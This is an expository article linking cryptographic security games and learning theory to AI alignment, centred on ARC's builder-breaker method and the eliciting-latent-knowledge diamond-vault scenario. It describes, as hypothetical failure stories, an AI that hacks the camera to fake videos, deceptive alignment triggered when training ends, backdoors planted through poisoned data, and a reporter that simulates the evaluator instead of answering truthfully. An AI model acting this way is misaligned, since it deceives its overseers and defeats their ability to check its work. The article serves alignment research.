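# Stating alignment problems as cryptographic-style adversarial games

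## What a security game is and why cryptography uses one

A security game is a precisely specified contest between a challenger and an adversary. Cryptographers define a scheme as secure if no efficient adversary can win its game noticeably more often than by guessing. AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, has no agreed definition of success of this kind. Some researchers, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, have tried to supply one by writing parts of the problem as games with exact rules. They combine games from cryptography with learning theory's measures of how complicated a class of functions is.

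### The parts of a game

The adversary is any algorithm that tries to break a scheme, and the challenger is an algorithm that runs the scheme honestly. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, describes the stages of a typical game. First, the challenger generates the keys and usually gives the adversary the public one. The adversary then gathers information, often through an oracle, a black box that answers one permitted kind of query, such as a request to encrypt a message, without revealing the key. In the challenge stage, the adversary attempts something that should be infeasible, and a yes-or-no rule determines whether it won. The game is a probability experiment that nobody has to run, and security depends on how often the adversary would win over all the random choices in the game.

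The rules of a security game limit what the adversary can see and compute, but not its strategy. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, give the general form of a security definition as "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Nobody can list in advance the tricks an attacker might try, so they assume nothing about how the adversary uses its power, which makes the definition a worst-case one.

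### Two messages and one ciphertext

The standard example for public-key encryption runs as follows.

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and publishes the public key, with which anyone can encrypt. It keeps the private key, which decrypts.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to get a bit b, encrypts m_b and hands over the resulting ciphertext.
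4. The adversary outputs a guess b′ and wins if b′ = b.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the adversary by its advantage, 2·Pr[b′ = b] − 1. The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for an adversary that always wins; an adversary that wins 51% of the time has advantage 0.02. The advantage also equals the probability that the adversary answers 1 when b is 1, minus the probability that it answers 1 when b is 0. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) describes an adversary with advantage 0.9 as doing well and one with advantage 2⁻⁴⁰ as doing badly, and says that one with a negative advantage should swap its answers.

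The adversary can always win this game against the plain form of RSA, a well-known public-key scheme. Plain RSA encrypts a message by raising it to a fixed power and keeping the remainder after division by n, a product of two secret primes. Suppose n = 77, the power is 7, and the adversary chooses the messages 2 and 3. Since 2⁷ = 128, the message 2 encrypts to 51, and since 3⁷ = 2187, the message 3 encrypts to 31. The power and n are both public, so the adversary can calculate both results and compare them with what the challenger sends. If the challenger sends 51, the message was 2. The adversary therefore has advantage 1, and it doesn't need the secret factors 7 and 11.

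Any deterministic public-key scheme, meaning one that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, loses in this way, however long its keys are. A deterministic secret-key scheme also loses once the adversary has an oracle that encrypts messages of its choice. Keeler and Smyth point out that in an election, an attacker could encrypt each candidate's name and match the results against the voters' encrypted ballots.

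Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, responded with a randomized scheme. To send the bit 0, the sender picks a random number x and sends the remainder of x² after division by n. To send a 1, the sender uses y·x² instead, where y is a published number that is not a square modulo n but passes the one quick test that squares also pass. With n = 77 and y = 6, the choices x = 2, 3 and 10 turn a 0 into 4, 9 or 23, and a 1 into 24, 54 or 61. Even here, each bit has fifteen possible ciphertexts. The receiver knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and decrypts by taking the remainder after division by 7. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 9 (remainder 2) decrypts to 0 and 24 (remainder 3) decrypts to 1. When n is realistically large, an adversary that encrypts both messages and compares the results with the ciphertext it was given will almost never find a match.

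Of course, anyone can factor 77, and an adversary with unlimited time can factor any n. Cryptographers therefore require the bound to hold only for efficient adversaries, usually those whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter κ, such as the key length. For every one of them, the definition requires

Pr[b′ = b] ≤ ½ + negl(κ),

where negl(κ) is a negligible function: one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in κ, as 2^(−κ) does. Rogaway prefers a "concrete" style, which leaves out "efficient" and "negligible", states how much advantage a given amount of computing can buy, and lets the user of the scheme decide how much is too much.

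Calling a scheme "secure" means little without naming the game, because a small change in what the adversary may ask can reverse the result. The coin-flipping scheme, for example, is no longer secure if the adversary also has an oracle that decrypts any ciphertext except the challenge. If the challenge is 24, the adversary multiplies it by the square 4 to get 96, which is 19 modulo 77, and asks the oracle to decrypt 19. Multiplying by a square does not change the hidden bit, so the oracle's answer is also the bit hidden in the challenge.

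### What the definition replaced, and what it made possible

Defining what encryption should achieve is surprisingly hard. Katz and Lindell report the answers their students give. "No adversary can find the key" fails because a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted would pass. "No adversary can find the message" would allow a scheme to reveal 90% of an employment contract, including the salary. "No adversary can find any character" would still allow a scheme to reveal whether the salary is above $100,000. Forbidding leaks of "meaningful" information doesn't specify what is meaningful, or to whom.

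Goldwasser and Micali were responding to a flaw in an earlier protocol for playing cards over the telephone. Its encryption function was hard to invert, but Richard Lipton showed that one bit of information about the hidden cards was easy to compute. Goldwasser and Micali's remedy, semantic security, covers every kind of partial information. The definition involves two tasks. In the first, the adversary must guess some fact f(m) about a random message m without seeing anything, so its best strategy is to guess the most likely value. In the second, it sees an encryption of m and may choose f. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better at the second task than at the first. For example, if 70% of salaries in a company are below $100,000, an eavesdropper can guess "below" and be right 70% of the time without the ciphertext. Seeing the ciphertext must not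 raise that figure by more than a negligible amount.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme that is secure in the two-message game is also semantically secure, though the two definitions look quite different. Sloan (1986) later showed in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* that their two definitions and a third by Andrew Yao are essentially equivalent. This equivalence is some reason to think that the three definitions capture the intended idea of security.

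Once security was defined as a game, cryptographers could prove a scheme secure by reduction, which means showing that anyone who wins the game could also solve a problem believed to be hard. For the coin-flipping scheme on single bits, suppose some efficient adversary can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1. Then someone who doesn't know the factors of n can test whether a number z is a square modulo n by giving z to the adversary as the challenge. They take a guess of "0" to mean that z is a square, and they are right as often as the adversary is. No efficient method for this problem is known, so Goldwasser and Micali assumed that none exists and concluded that no such adversary does either. For longer messages, they changed one message into the other a bit at a time and looked for the step where the adversary's behavior changes.

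Definitions also let people compare schemes on something other than speed. If two schemes are equally fast, Katz and Lindell would choose the one that meets the stronger definition, or the one whose proof needs the weaker assumption. Rogaway found that definitions help attackers too. Authenticated encryption, which is meant to keep a message secret and show that nobody has altered it, had no formal definition until about 2000. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency published a scheme, which Rogaway broke in less than a day and another team broke independently. Rogaway attributed the failure to the agency's designers lacking a definition of what they were building.

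When a definition itself is faulty, people can also find the faulty line. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare defined security for protocols that give two parties a shared temporary key. Charles Rackoff then produced an example that met the definition but was unsafe in some applications. Rogaway and Bellare traced the problem to a rule requiring the adversary's test of the key to be its last action, and removed it.

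### What a security proof does not cover

A security proof covers only the attacks included in its model, and real attackers can use others. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with sound proofs that engineers put on smart cards. Attackers worked out the key by measuring changes in the card's power consumption during encryption. Neither the proof nor the definition contained an error, but the game did not include power measurements among the attacker's moves. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes's survey of their own long-running critiques, lists such side channels under inadequate definitions, along with message padding in SSL/TLS, the protocol family that protects web traffic.

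The assumption can fail as well. Anyone who can factor n can break the coin-flipping scheme, and a large quantum computer could factor n efficiently. The scheme would then be insecure, even though the theorem would still be true. Other proofs idealize a component. In the random-oracle model, every party can query a perfectly random function, which engineers later replace with an ordinary hash function. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed a protocol that is secure in that model but insecure with every real replacement. Rogaway still defends the model as a useful abstraction, arguing that the usual model also ignores time, power and radiation.

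### Learning from examples

Some of the games for alignment depend on how hard it is to learn a function from samples of its behavior. Leslie Valiant proposed the standard account in 1984. A learner receives random inputs, each labeled correctly by an unknown function from a known class. The class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any error rate ε and failure probability δ, some finite number of examples lets the learner find a function that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must be enough for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

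A threshold function, for example, labels a number 1 if it is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The learner can estimate t as the smallest example labeled 1, and it then errs only on inputs between t and that estimate. Its error exceeds ε only if no example fell in the interval just above t that contains a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that m examples all miss that interval is (1 − ε)^m. Ninety examples are enough to keep the error within 5% with at least 99% probability, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01.

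The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which label everything between two endpoints 1, can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1, so their VC dimension is 2. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

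This counts only examples and leaves out computing time, which can be large even when few examples are needed. A class with one function for each κ-bit key has only 2^κ members, so its VC dimension is at most κ and a modest number of examples determines the function well enough. But cryptographers build such classes, called pseudorandom functions, so that no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs from random ones. An efficient learner that could predict the outputs would be able to tell them apart.

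### Backdoors

A backdoor changes how a function behaves on a chosen input, called the trigger, and leaves its behavior the same on almost all other inputs. If the change affects one input in a million, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Backdoors can enter an AI model through its training data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who slip poisoned examples into huge pre-training datasets, where they are hard to spot and can have lasting effects on the model. Backdoors also matter to alignment researchers because a model might cooperate whenever it detects training and stop when it does not, which is called deceptive alignment. The cue that training is over would work much like a trigger.

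How well an adversary can hide a backdoor depends on which functions it may use. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the original function labels everything from 0.5 upwards as 1. If the adversary can only use threshold functions and wants the input 0.2 labeled 1, it has to move the threshold down to 0.2, which changes the labels of 30% of all inputs. If it can use intervals instead, and the original function labels everything 0, it can change only the labels in a tiny interval around 0.2.

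### Four tests of a definition

Four tests help to judge whether other people can build on a game proposed as a definition of safety.

An outsider should be able to tell who won a security game. This is easy when the challenge is to factor a number into two primes, because anyone can multiply the primes to check the answer. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor sorts cryptographic assumptions by how hard it would be to show them false, and finds some that fit none of the categories. One of these is that any program able to produce certain pairs of numbers must "know" the secret exponent behind them. A critic could present a program that produces the pairs, but it would still be unclear whether someone cleverer could extract the exponent from it. Games about AI can have a similar problem. Villa and colleagues' game depends on a rule that decides whether an output is helpful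 and harmless. They take the rule as given because they see no way to define correctness or usefulness by algorithm for a general-purpose system.

Each clause in a security game should rule out a known attack. For example, the decryption oracle refuses to decrypt the challenge ciphertext because otherwise the adversary could ask it for the answer. A clause that nobody can justify this way may be unnecessary, or it may be a mistake like the one Rackoff exposed.

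A security game should allow theorems showing that some schemes are secure and that others are not. In the two-message game, the coin-flipping scheme is secure if recognizing squares is hard, while no deterministic public-key scheme is secure. If every scheme passed, or none could, designers could not use the game to decide what to build.

Finally, later authors should reuse the definition or vary it. Rogaway judges a definition mainly by how many people and papers use it and whether they say anything interesting with it. Popularity can mislead, though. A 2012 definition for encrypting long messages piece by piece caught on so fast that by 2014 the designers of a dozen entries in an international competition claimed to meet it. In *An Obsession with Definitions*, Rogaway (2019) recounts how he and his co-authors came to think it was wrong. Among other things, it effectively ruled out decrypting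 piece by piece, which anyone short of memory would need as much as encrypting that way. They wrote a new definition to replace it.

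## The builder and the breaker: testing alignment proposals by counterexample

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, looks for alignment methods by alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI that might be safe and thinking of a plausible story about how it would fail. He describes this approach in *My research methodology* (2021). Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented it as a game between a "builder", who proposes training strategies, and a "breaker", who looks for counterexamples. The game has no exact rule for deciding who won. Christiano thinks there is a precise problem underneath it that nobody has yet managed to state.

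The breaker mainly tries to show that a strategy could lead to "egregious misalignment", Christiano's term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A strategy also fails if it is uncompetitive, for example because it needs far more computation than training a similar AI without the safety measures. Otherwise, the builder could win by proposing an AI too weak or too expensive for anyone to use.

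### A round of the game

Christiano and colleagues apply the game to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Each round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. This is a sketch of a possible world, including how the AI makes its predictions and how people answer the training questions.
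3. The builder describes the model that they hope training will produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. They may ask for more details and look for a contradiction, or argue that training would produce the good model after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, play returns to step 2 and the breaker needs a new counterexample. If the breaker wins, play returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. Before starting over, the builder often returns to step 3 and revises the description of the good model, perhaps using an idea from the breaker's bad model.

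In the ELK version, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. For example, an AI guarding a diamond might predict that a camera will keep showing a diamond because a convincing fake will replace the real one. If the AI then answers that the diamond is still in the room, the breaker has a strong case.

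Neither player starts with much detail. The builder usually offers a broad idea, such as training only on questions that people can answer confidently, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy based on it. If the breaker struggles, the builder adds detail, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues ask only that each player could be more precise if necessary, much as mathematicians write informal proofs that they expect someone could formalize.

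The process can end well in two ways. The builder may find a strategy that nobody can break, which is then ready for experiments. Or the breaker may find a hard case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt that the problem is solvable. In *My research methodology*, Christiano counts such a case as a second "victory condition", because it would show what makes alignment difficult and which extra assumptions any working strategy would need. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, saw a precedent in the work of Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing. When Lynch and her colleagues didn't know whether a task was possible, they worked on an algorithm until they got stuck, then on an impossibility proof, and then on the algorithm again.

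Even if nobody can break a strategy, that does not prove it is safe, and Christiano does not expect to get a proof. At best, he expects convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure story. He also expects the practical work that follows to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work.

### Three failure stories

Christiano's examples show how much a breaker may assume. In his simplest proposal, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best expected rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans would give it control of the cameras in ways no rater would notice, and a faked video can look better than any real outcome. Christiano thinks this is likely to happen eventually, though he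 isn't sure. He rejects the proposal anyway, because he sees nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the world.

The next proposal, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants that break hard questions into easier ones. In Christiano's failure story, an AI has learned how the physical world works by searching through a huge number of possible models. It can predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The assistants cannot get this information because the search was too large for them to divide among themselves and repeat. People who refuse to use the AI's model fall behind competitors who do use it, but people who use it again cannot tell a good plan from one that ends with faked videos.

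Imitative generalization is a response to that story. People search for a model of the world that they can understand and use to predict the data themselves, instead of training an AI on the data directly. In Christiano's failure story for this proposal, the best model describes only atoms, and someone can read the video data directly off the simulated atoms. Any model that predicts the video equally well has to include all of this detail. Adding an account of how atoms make up people and cameras would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out.

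Christiano then found that this last story was flawed, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of atoms in a world that includes the computer itself. He repaired the story by supposing that the AI uses a simpler model, which does not have to describe atoms but is still unfamiliar to people. This brought the difficulty back, and he returned to looking for a better proposal.

He admits that the story is exotic and says he included it partly to show how broadly he uses the word "plausible". A story may be strange as long as it doesn't contradict an assumption about reality that an alignment strategy could reasonably rely on. If it does contradict one, he writes the assumption down and discards the stories that violate it. One assumption he has used this way is "strategy stealing", roughly the idea that people with aligned AI can gain influence over the future by copying whatever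 strategies would work for a misaligned AI.

### The logical form

The builder is trying to establish a statement of this form:

there is a proposal x such that, for every plausible world y, x is safe in y.

A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that programmers have a standard technique for statements of this kind, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A computer has to find a program x that behaves correctly on every input y. It picks a candidate and searches for an input on which the candidate fails. If it finds one, it adds the input to a list, looks for a new candidate that handles everything on the list, and searches for failures again. This replaces a hard question about all programs and all inputs with a series of easier searches, each for a single program or a single input.

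Course notes from the University of Washington work through a small example in which the computer must choose a constant c so that c·x equals x + x for every x. The list is empty at first, so any constant is acceptable, and the computer picks c = 0. The check finds that this fails for x = 1, where c·x is 0 but should be 2. With x = 1 on the list, the only possible constant is c = 2. The next check finds no counterexample, so the search ends after two rounds.

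Christiano's process has the same structure. He keeps a collection of strategies and failure stories, and he tries to design each new strategy to handle the stories that defeated the earlier ones. However, if the computer finds no counterexample to c = 2, that proves none exists, whereas people who find no counterexample to an alignment strategy may have overlooked one.

The definition of secure encryption also has this form: there is a scheme such that, for every efficient adversary, the advantage is negligible. Nobody can test a scheme against every efficient adversary either, but a reduction covers them all at once. Cryptographers can use reductions because "efficient adversary", unlike "plausible world", has an exact definition.

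### Reasons for aiming at the worst case

Most techniques for avoiding misalignment depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as how they will generalize and how they will change as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works whatever those facts turn out to be. He accepts that this may be impossible, but gives three reasons it could be easier than finding one for the networks people build.

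Testing proposals by counterexample makes iteration fast, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it will behave in practice. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Researchers can also use toy cases, since an algorithm that works in every case has to work in the simple ones. Finally, an algorithm that holds up against a very wide range of failure stories has a good chance of working on future AI systems, even if nobody can predict what those systems will look like.

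"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a further reason, the concern that a strategy which works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop a replacement. The paper also aimed to study problems that were hard to reach by experiment because the models of 2021 were too weak. This argument about weak models has less force now that models are far more capable, though it still applies to systems well beyond the current ones.

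Many people told Christiano that his stories were unrealistic, since no neural network would learn to simulate atoms or deduce facts from a list of axioms. He replied that a powerful network's reasoning will be messy but will probably include similar steps. He also knew of no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated, so he doubted that a scheme that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. This is a reasonable argument for starting with simple cases, but it gives less support to the hope that a scheme that handles them will also handle messy ones. Christiano says he would have to move on to those later.

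In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. The ELK report puts his chance of solving the narrower problem of ELK in the worst case at perhaps 50%. He calls the basis for his optimism a "soup of optimistic intuitions". He argues that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists, and that the worst-case version of alignment resembles those problems more than it resembles engineering. He also put the chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter at around 50%.

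Christiano also has the intuition that an AI that turns against its developers must be the result of an avoidable mistake. A commenter objected that optimizing for almost anything produces misalignment by default, and that nobody can yet write even a skeleton of the code that would prevent it. Christiano replied that insecure software is also the default in some sense, and that both failures still seem preventable. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since programmers know a good deal about how to write secure software and still often fail to do it.

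### The comparison with early cryptography

Christiano recognizes that most theorists would find his method unusual. To them, an algorithm's worst case is something like a particular graph on which it runs slowly, while in the builder-breaker method it is a plausible story about a misaligned AI. He calls this "a real, big divergence" and expects it to make traditional theorists reluctant to take part.

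He argues that cryptography once worked in a similar way. Its early researchers told stories about how someone could learn something about a secret, and these stories only gradually developed into definitions such as semantic security. Cryptographers also worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true, and zero-knowledge proofs, which do this without revealing anything else. Some still return to informal stories when they need a new definition.

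Christiano concedes two differences between his approach and theoretical computer science. First, theorists there usually pass through this stage quickly and then spend their time on precise definitions. He attributes this partly to academic taste, and notes that very few people have worked on alignment in his way, so alignment may not have taken unusually long. Second, a theorist can specify a graph completely by listing its points and connections, but nobody can specify a whole world. He thinks this is usually a matter of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph and a breaker can specify the parts of a story that matter. In a toy scenario, the breaker could state exactly which formal language an AI reasons in and the order in which it searches for proofs.

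The history of cryptography shows that a field can begin with informal stories and end with exact definitions. But early cryptographers could check their counterexamples. When Richard Lipton found that the protocol for playing cards over the telephone leaked a bit of information, anyone could compute the bit and confirm that he was right. The breaker's story about a future AI that fakes its camera feeds has no comparable check, so people can keep disagreeing about whether it is a real counterexample.

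### Objections from other researchers

Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the method but could not see how to apply it himself. He asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to justify abandoning a strategy. People had objected to iterated amplification years earlier, for instance that it seemed unable to translate between two languages with helpers who knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later story about hidden information was a clearer and more general version of the same objection, so he wondered what had changed. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He added that amplification had probably never been free of failure stories, and that he had hoped to fix it without too many big changes.

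Shah then gave a story that seemed to defeat every proposal. In it, an AI learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation its designers considered but fails in one they missed, and then that situation arises. Christiano said that he often starts from a story like this, then asks what the rule of thumb is, what the situation is, and why the result is a catastrophe. He adds details until he either finds a contradiction or decides that the story is plausible enough. He can't make the story complete, because he could never fill in a billion parameters one at a time.

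Christiano agreed that this takes discretion. Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions yet, but that this was a comment on his own ability to use the method, not on its quality. The need for discretion is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a shared definition, because two competent players could disagree about who won a round. The ELK version leaves less to discretion. Shah's general story would not win there because it doesn't show that the AI knew the right answer to a question and gave a wrong one.

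Wei Dai, who has a background in cryptography, asked why the comparison with cryptography had not made Christiano much more pessimistic. Dai had argued earlier that cryptographers needed decades to refine the idea of security into exact definitions and then find algorithms that met them. Meanwhile, according to Dai, all of the first public-key algorithms people deployed turned out to be broken. Dai expected the same process to take even longer in alignment, because concepts are harder to define and experiments are harder to run. Ideas that are only roughly right could even do harm by making people feel safe enough to build more powerful AI.

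A proof does not necessarily prevent this kind of failure. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with an encryption scheme by Michael Rabin. The scheme encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by a number n. In 1979, Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt its messages only if they could factor n, and the scheme became known as "provably secure". Suppose that n is 77 and that an attacker can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. They square 10, which gives 23, and ask for the decryption of 23. Four numbers have this square modulo 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the answer is 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77 and so reveals the secret key. An answer of 32 works too, and after 10 or 67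 they can try again with another number. Rabin's theorem is still true, and it explains why the attack works. Because decrypting is as hard as factoring, a machine that decrypts on request also helps the attacker factor n.

Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he reviewed real cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But in his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a security proof does not cover, and systems fail mainly because people don't give security enough priority. He offered SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. He guessed that someone already knew of an important gap in its security proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

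Dai and Christiano therefore disagree about whether people who look hard for flaws usually find them in time. Some of the history supports Dai. Rogaway and Bellare were specialists, but their definition for shared keys contained a flaw that they missed and Rackoff found. Dai also asked Christiano what he would want to see before trusting an AI that might become superintelligent. Christiano said he would want proofs of whatever properties people can prove, along with extensive tests, including tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained under the worst conditions the safety argument allows.

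Christiano also wasn't sure that alignment behaves like a security problem. In cryptography, the attacker exists whatever the designer does, and the designer has to resist them. In alignment, the opponent would be the AI that the designer is training, so the aim is to avoid creating an opponent at all. This difference could help the builder, who may be able to show that training never produces a hostile model and would then not need to defend against everything such a model could do. But to show this, the builder would need a theory of what training produces, which security definitions do not supply.

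Shimi accepted only one of Christiano's three reasons for thinking the worst case might be easier, which concerned unknown future AI. He argued that a claim about every plausible story seems to require understanding how the algorithm behaves, which quick tests against one story at a time don't provide. He also worried that a solution may work on toy cases and fail in practice. Christiano replied that fast iteration and toy cases are useful until someone finds an algorithm that handles all the toy cases and has no obvious failure story, which he thought was a long way off. He left open how close such an algorithm would be to one that really works, but suspected it would have roughly the right shape.

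This reply justifies the method as a way to discard bad ideas, but it doesn't answer Shimi's point about universal claims. Shimi also noticed that "we cannot think of a failure story" is weaker than "there is no failure story". Christiano thought the distinction would matter only once a proposal survived. Researchers would then try to explain why nobody could find a failure story, and that explanation might be a strong argument for safety.

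### The missing parts of a security game

The table compares the builder-breaker method with the two-message game for encryption.

| | Two-message game | Builder-breaker method |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two algorithms | Two people, or one person in both roles |
| Limits on the attacker | Running time and permitted queries | The scenario must be plausible |
| Rule for winning | The adversary's guess equals the hidden bit | The players' judgment |
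| Failures that count | Winning noticeably more than half the time | Any plausible failure, however unlikely |
| Evidence that no attack works | A reduction to a hard problem | Failed attempts to find a counterexample |

The most important gap is the lack of a rule for what counts as "plausible", since plausibility limits the breaker the way a cryptographic definition limits the adversary. A breaker allowed to use any scenario could defeat every proposal, while a builder allowed to dismiss whatever seemed strange could save almost any of them. Christiano told Shah that a story is plausible if there is a plausible way to fill in all its details, which is circular as a definition. Another commenter suggested that a loose enough standard would amount to ruling out everything logically and physically possible. Christiano saw no need for a firm line and would be content if the most plausible remaining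 failure became less and less plausible over time, until it was obviously absurd.

Christiano and colleagues put the burden of proof on the builder. One of their counterexamples supposes that an AI can learn facts that people could not discover through science with similar resources. The builder might ask whether people could learn a particular fact by some method, and the breaker can answer "no" each time unless the builder finds a contradiction in those answers. This rule tells the players what to do when they are unsure, but whether they find a contradiction depends on what they know, so a round can end differently with different players.

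The method also has no rule about which assumptions the builder may add. Christiano added strategy stealing because he thought it made alignment possible. One commenter asked whether the builder could also assume that an AI's prediction errors carry only a low risk of disaster. A cryptographer can also choose a convenient assumption, but has to state it exactly, and others can then try to refute it or prove the same result without it.

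"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that its problem is unlikely to be formally defined until someone has solved it, and that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". The paper accepts this because every strategy it examined failed so clearly that nobody needed a definition to see it. That is a good defense of the verdicts against those strategies, but it would not help with a strategy that survived, because people would then have to judge whether the breaker's remaining stories were implausible.

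## Eliciting latent knowledge, round by round

Christiano and colleagues set their game in the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many sensors and actuators, and an AI operates them because people don't know how to combine them to stop a skilled robber. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. As in Christiano's simplest proposal, the AI then chooses the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest.

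This can fail in the same way as before, because people can't follow many of the plans and a faked video can look perfect. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. They would rather ask the AI what happened. A predictor that correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show presumably represents the hack somewhere in its calculations, so they add a reporter, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The builder has to find a way to train the reporter to answer honestly.

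### Two reporters with the same training score

To make the failure precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities, given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means fixing the observed variables and calculating the probabilities of the rest. People in this test case also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one.

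A small version needs only four variables in each net. The predictor's variables are the plan, the position of a certain carbon crystal, the contents of the camera's memory, and the video. The people's variables are the plan, whether the diamond is in the room, whether the camera is showing the room, and the video. In both nets, the plan affects the two middle variables, and those determine the video. However, the predictor's tables include the fact, unknown to people, that reading one memory address thousands of times corrupts the memory next to it and makes the camera replay an old picture.

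One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. It answers that the diamond is in the room if the crystal's coordinates lie inside the walls. Another, the human simulator, doesn't use the crystal or the memory. It works out what people would conclude from only the plan and the predicted video. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

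| Plan | What happens | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the door open | A robber takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Leave the door open and tape a photo over the lens | A robber takes the diamond | Photo of the diamond | No | No |
| Run thousands of commands that nobody can follow | A robber takes the diamond while the camera replays an old picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

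People can follow the first three plans and label them correctly for training, and both reporters get all three right. The reporters disagree on the last plan. Suppose people think that a plan they can't follow has a 10% chance of losing the diamond, and that the camera would hide a theft one time in a thousand. They then expect to see a diamond with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001. Once they see one, they put the chance of a theft at 0.0001 / 0.9001, or about 1 in 9,000. The human simulator repeats this calculation and answers "yes".

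Researchers still use these terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains language models on feedback from evaluators of varying quality and describes its problem as the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator.

### Training on easy questions

The builder's first strategy is to train the reporter only on situations people fully understand. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault and tamper with the camera only in obvious ways. The builder hopes the reporter will also answer harder questions honestly, because the predictor already represents what is happening and translating that representation into answers seems the natural way to use it.

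The breaker replies with the human simulator, which scores just as well in training. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their parameters to reduce the error. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter gradient descent would find, but under the rules of the game, the breaker only has to show that it could find the human simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this round into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and its reward. An evaluator rewards the agent for giving the answer the evaluator thinks most likely. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. During training, the same answers are then best for an agent that aims at the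 truth and for one that aims at the evaluator's opinion. A training strategy that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may therefore produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. The theorem shows that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty by itself. It does not show that training would usually produce the simulator or cover strategies that also use information about how an agent calculates its answers.

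Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people mislabel a case in a predictable way, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the direct translator. Friedl and colleagues also proved a version of this, in which every agent that earns the maximum reward gives dishonest answers when the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict.

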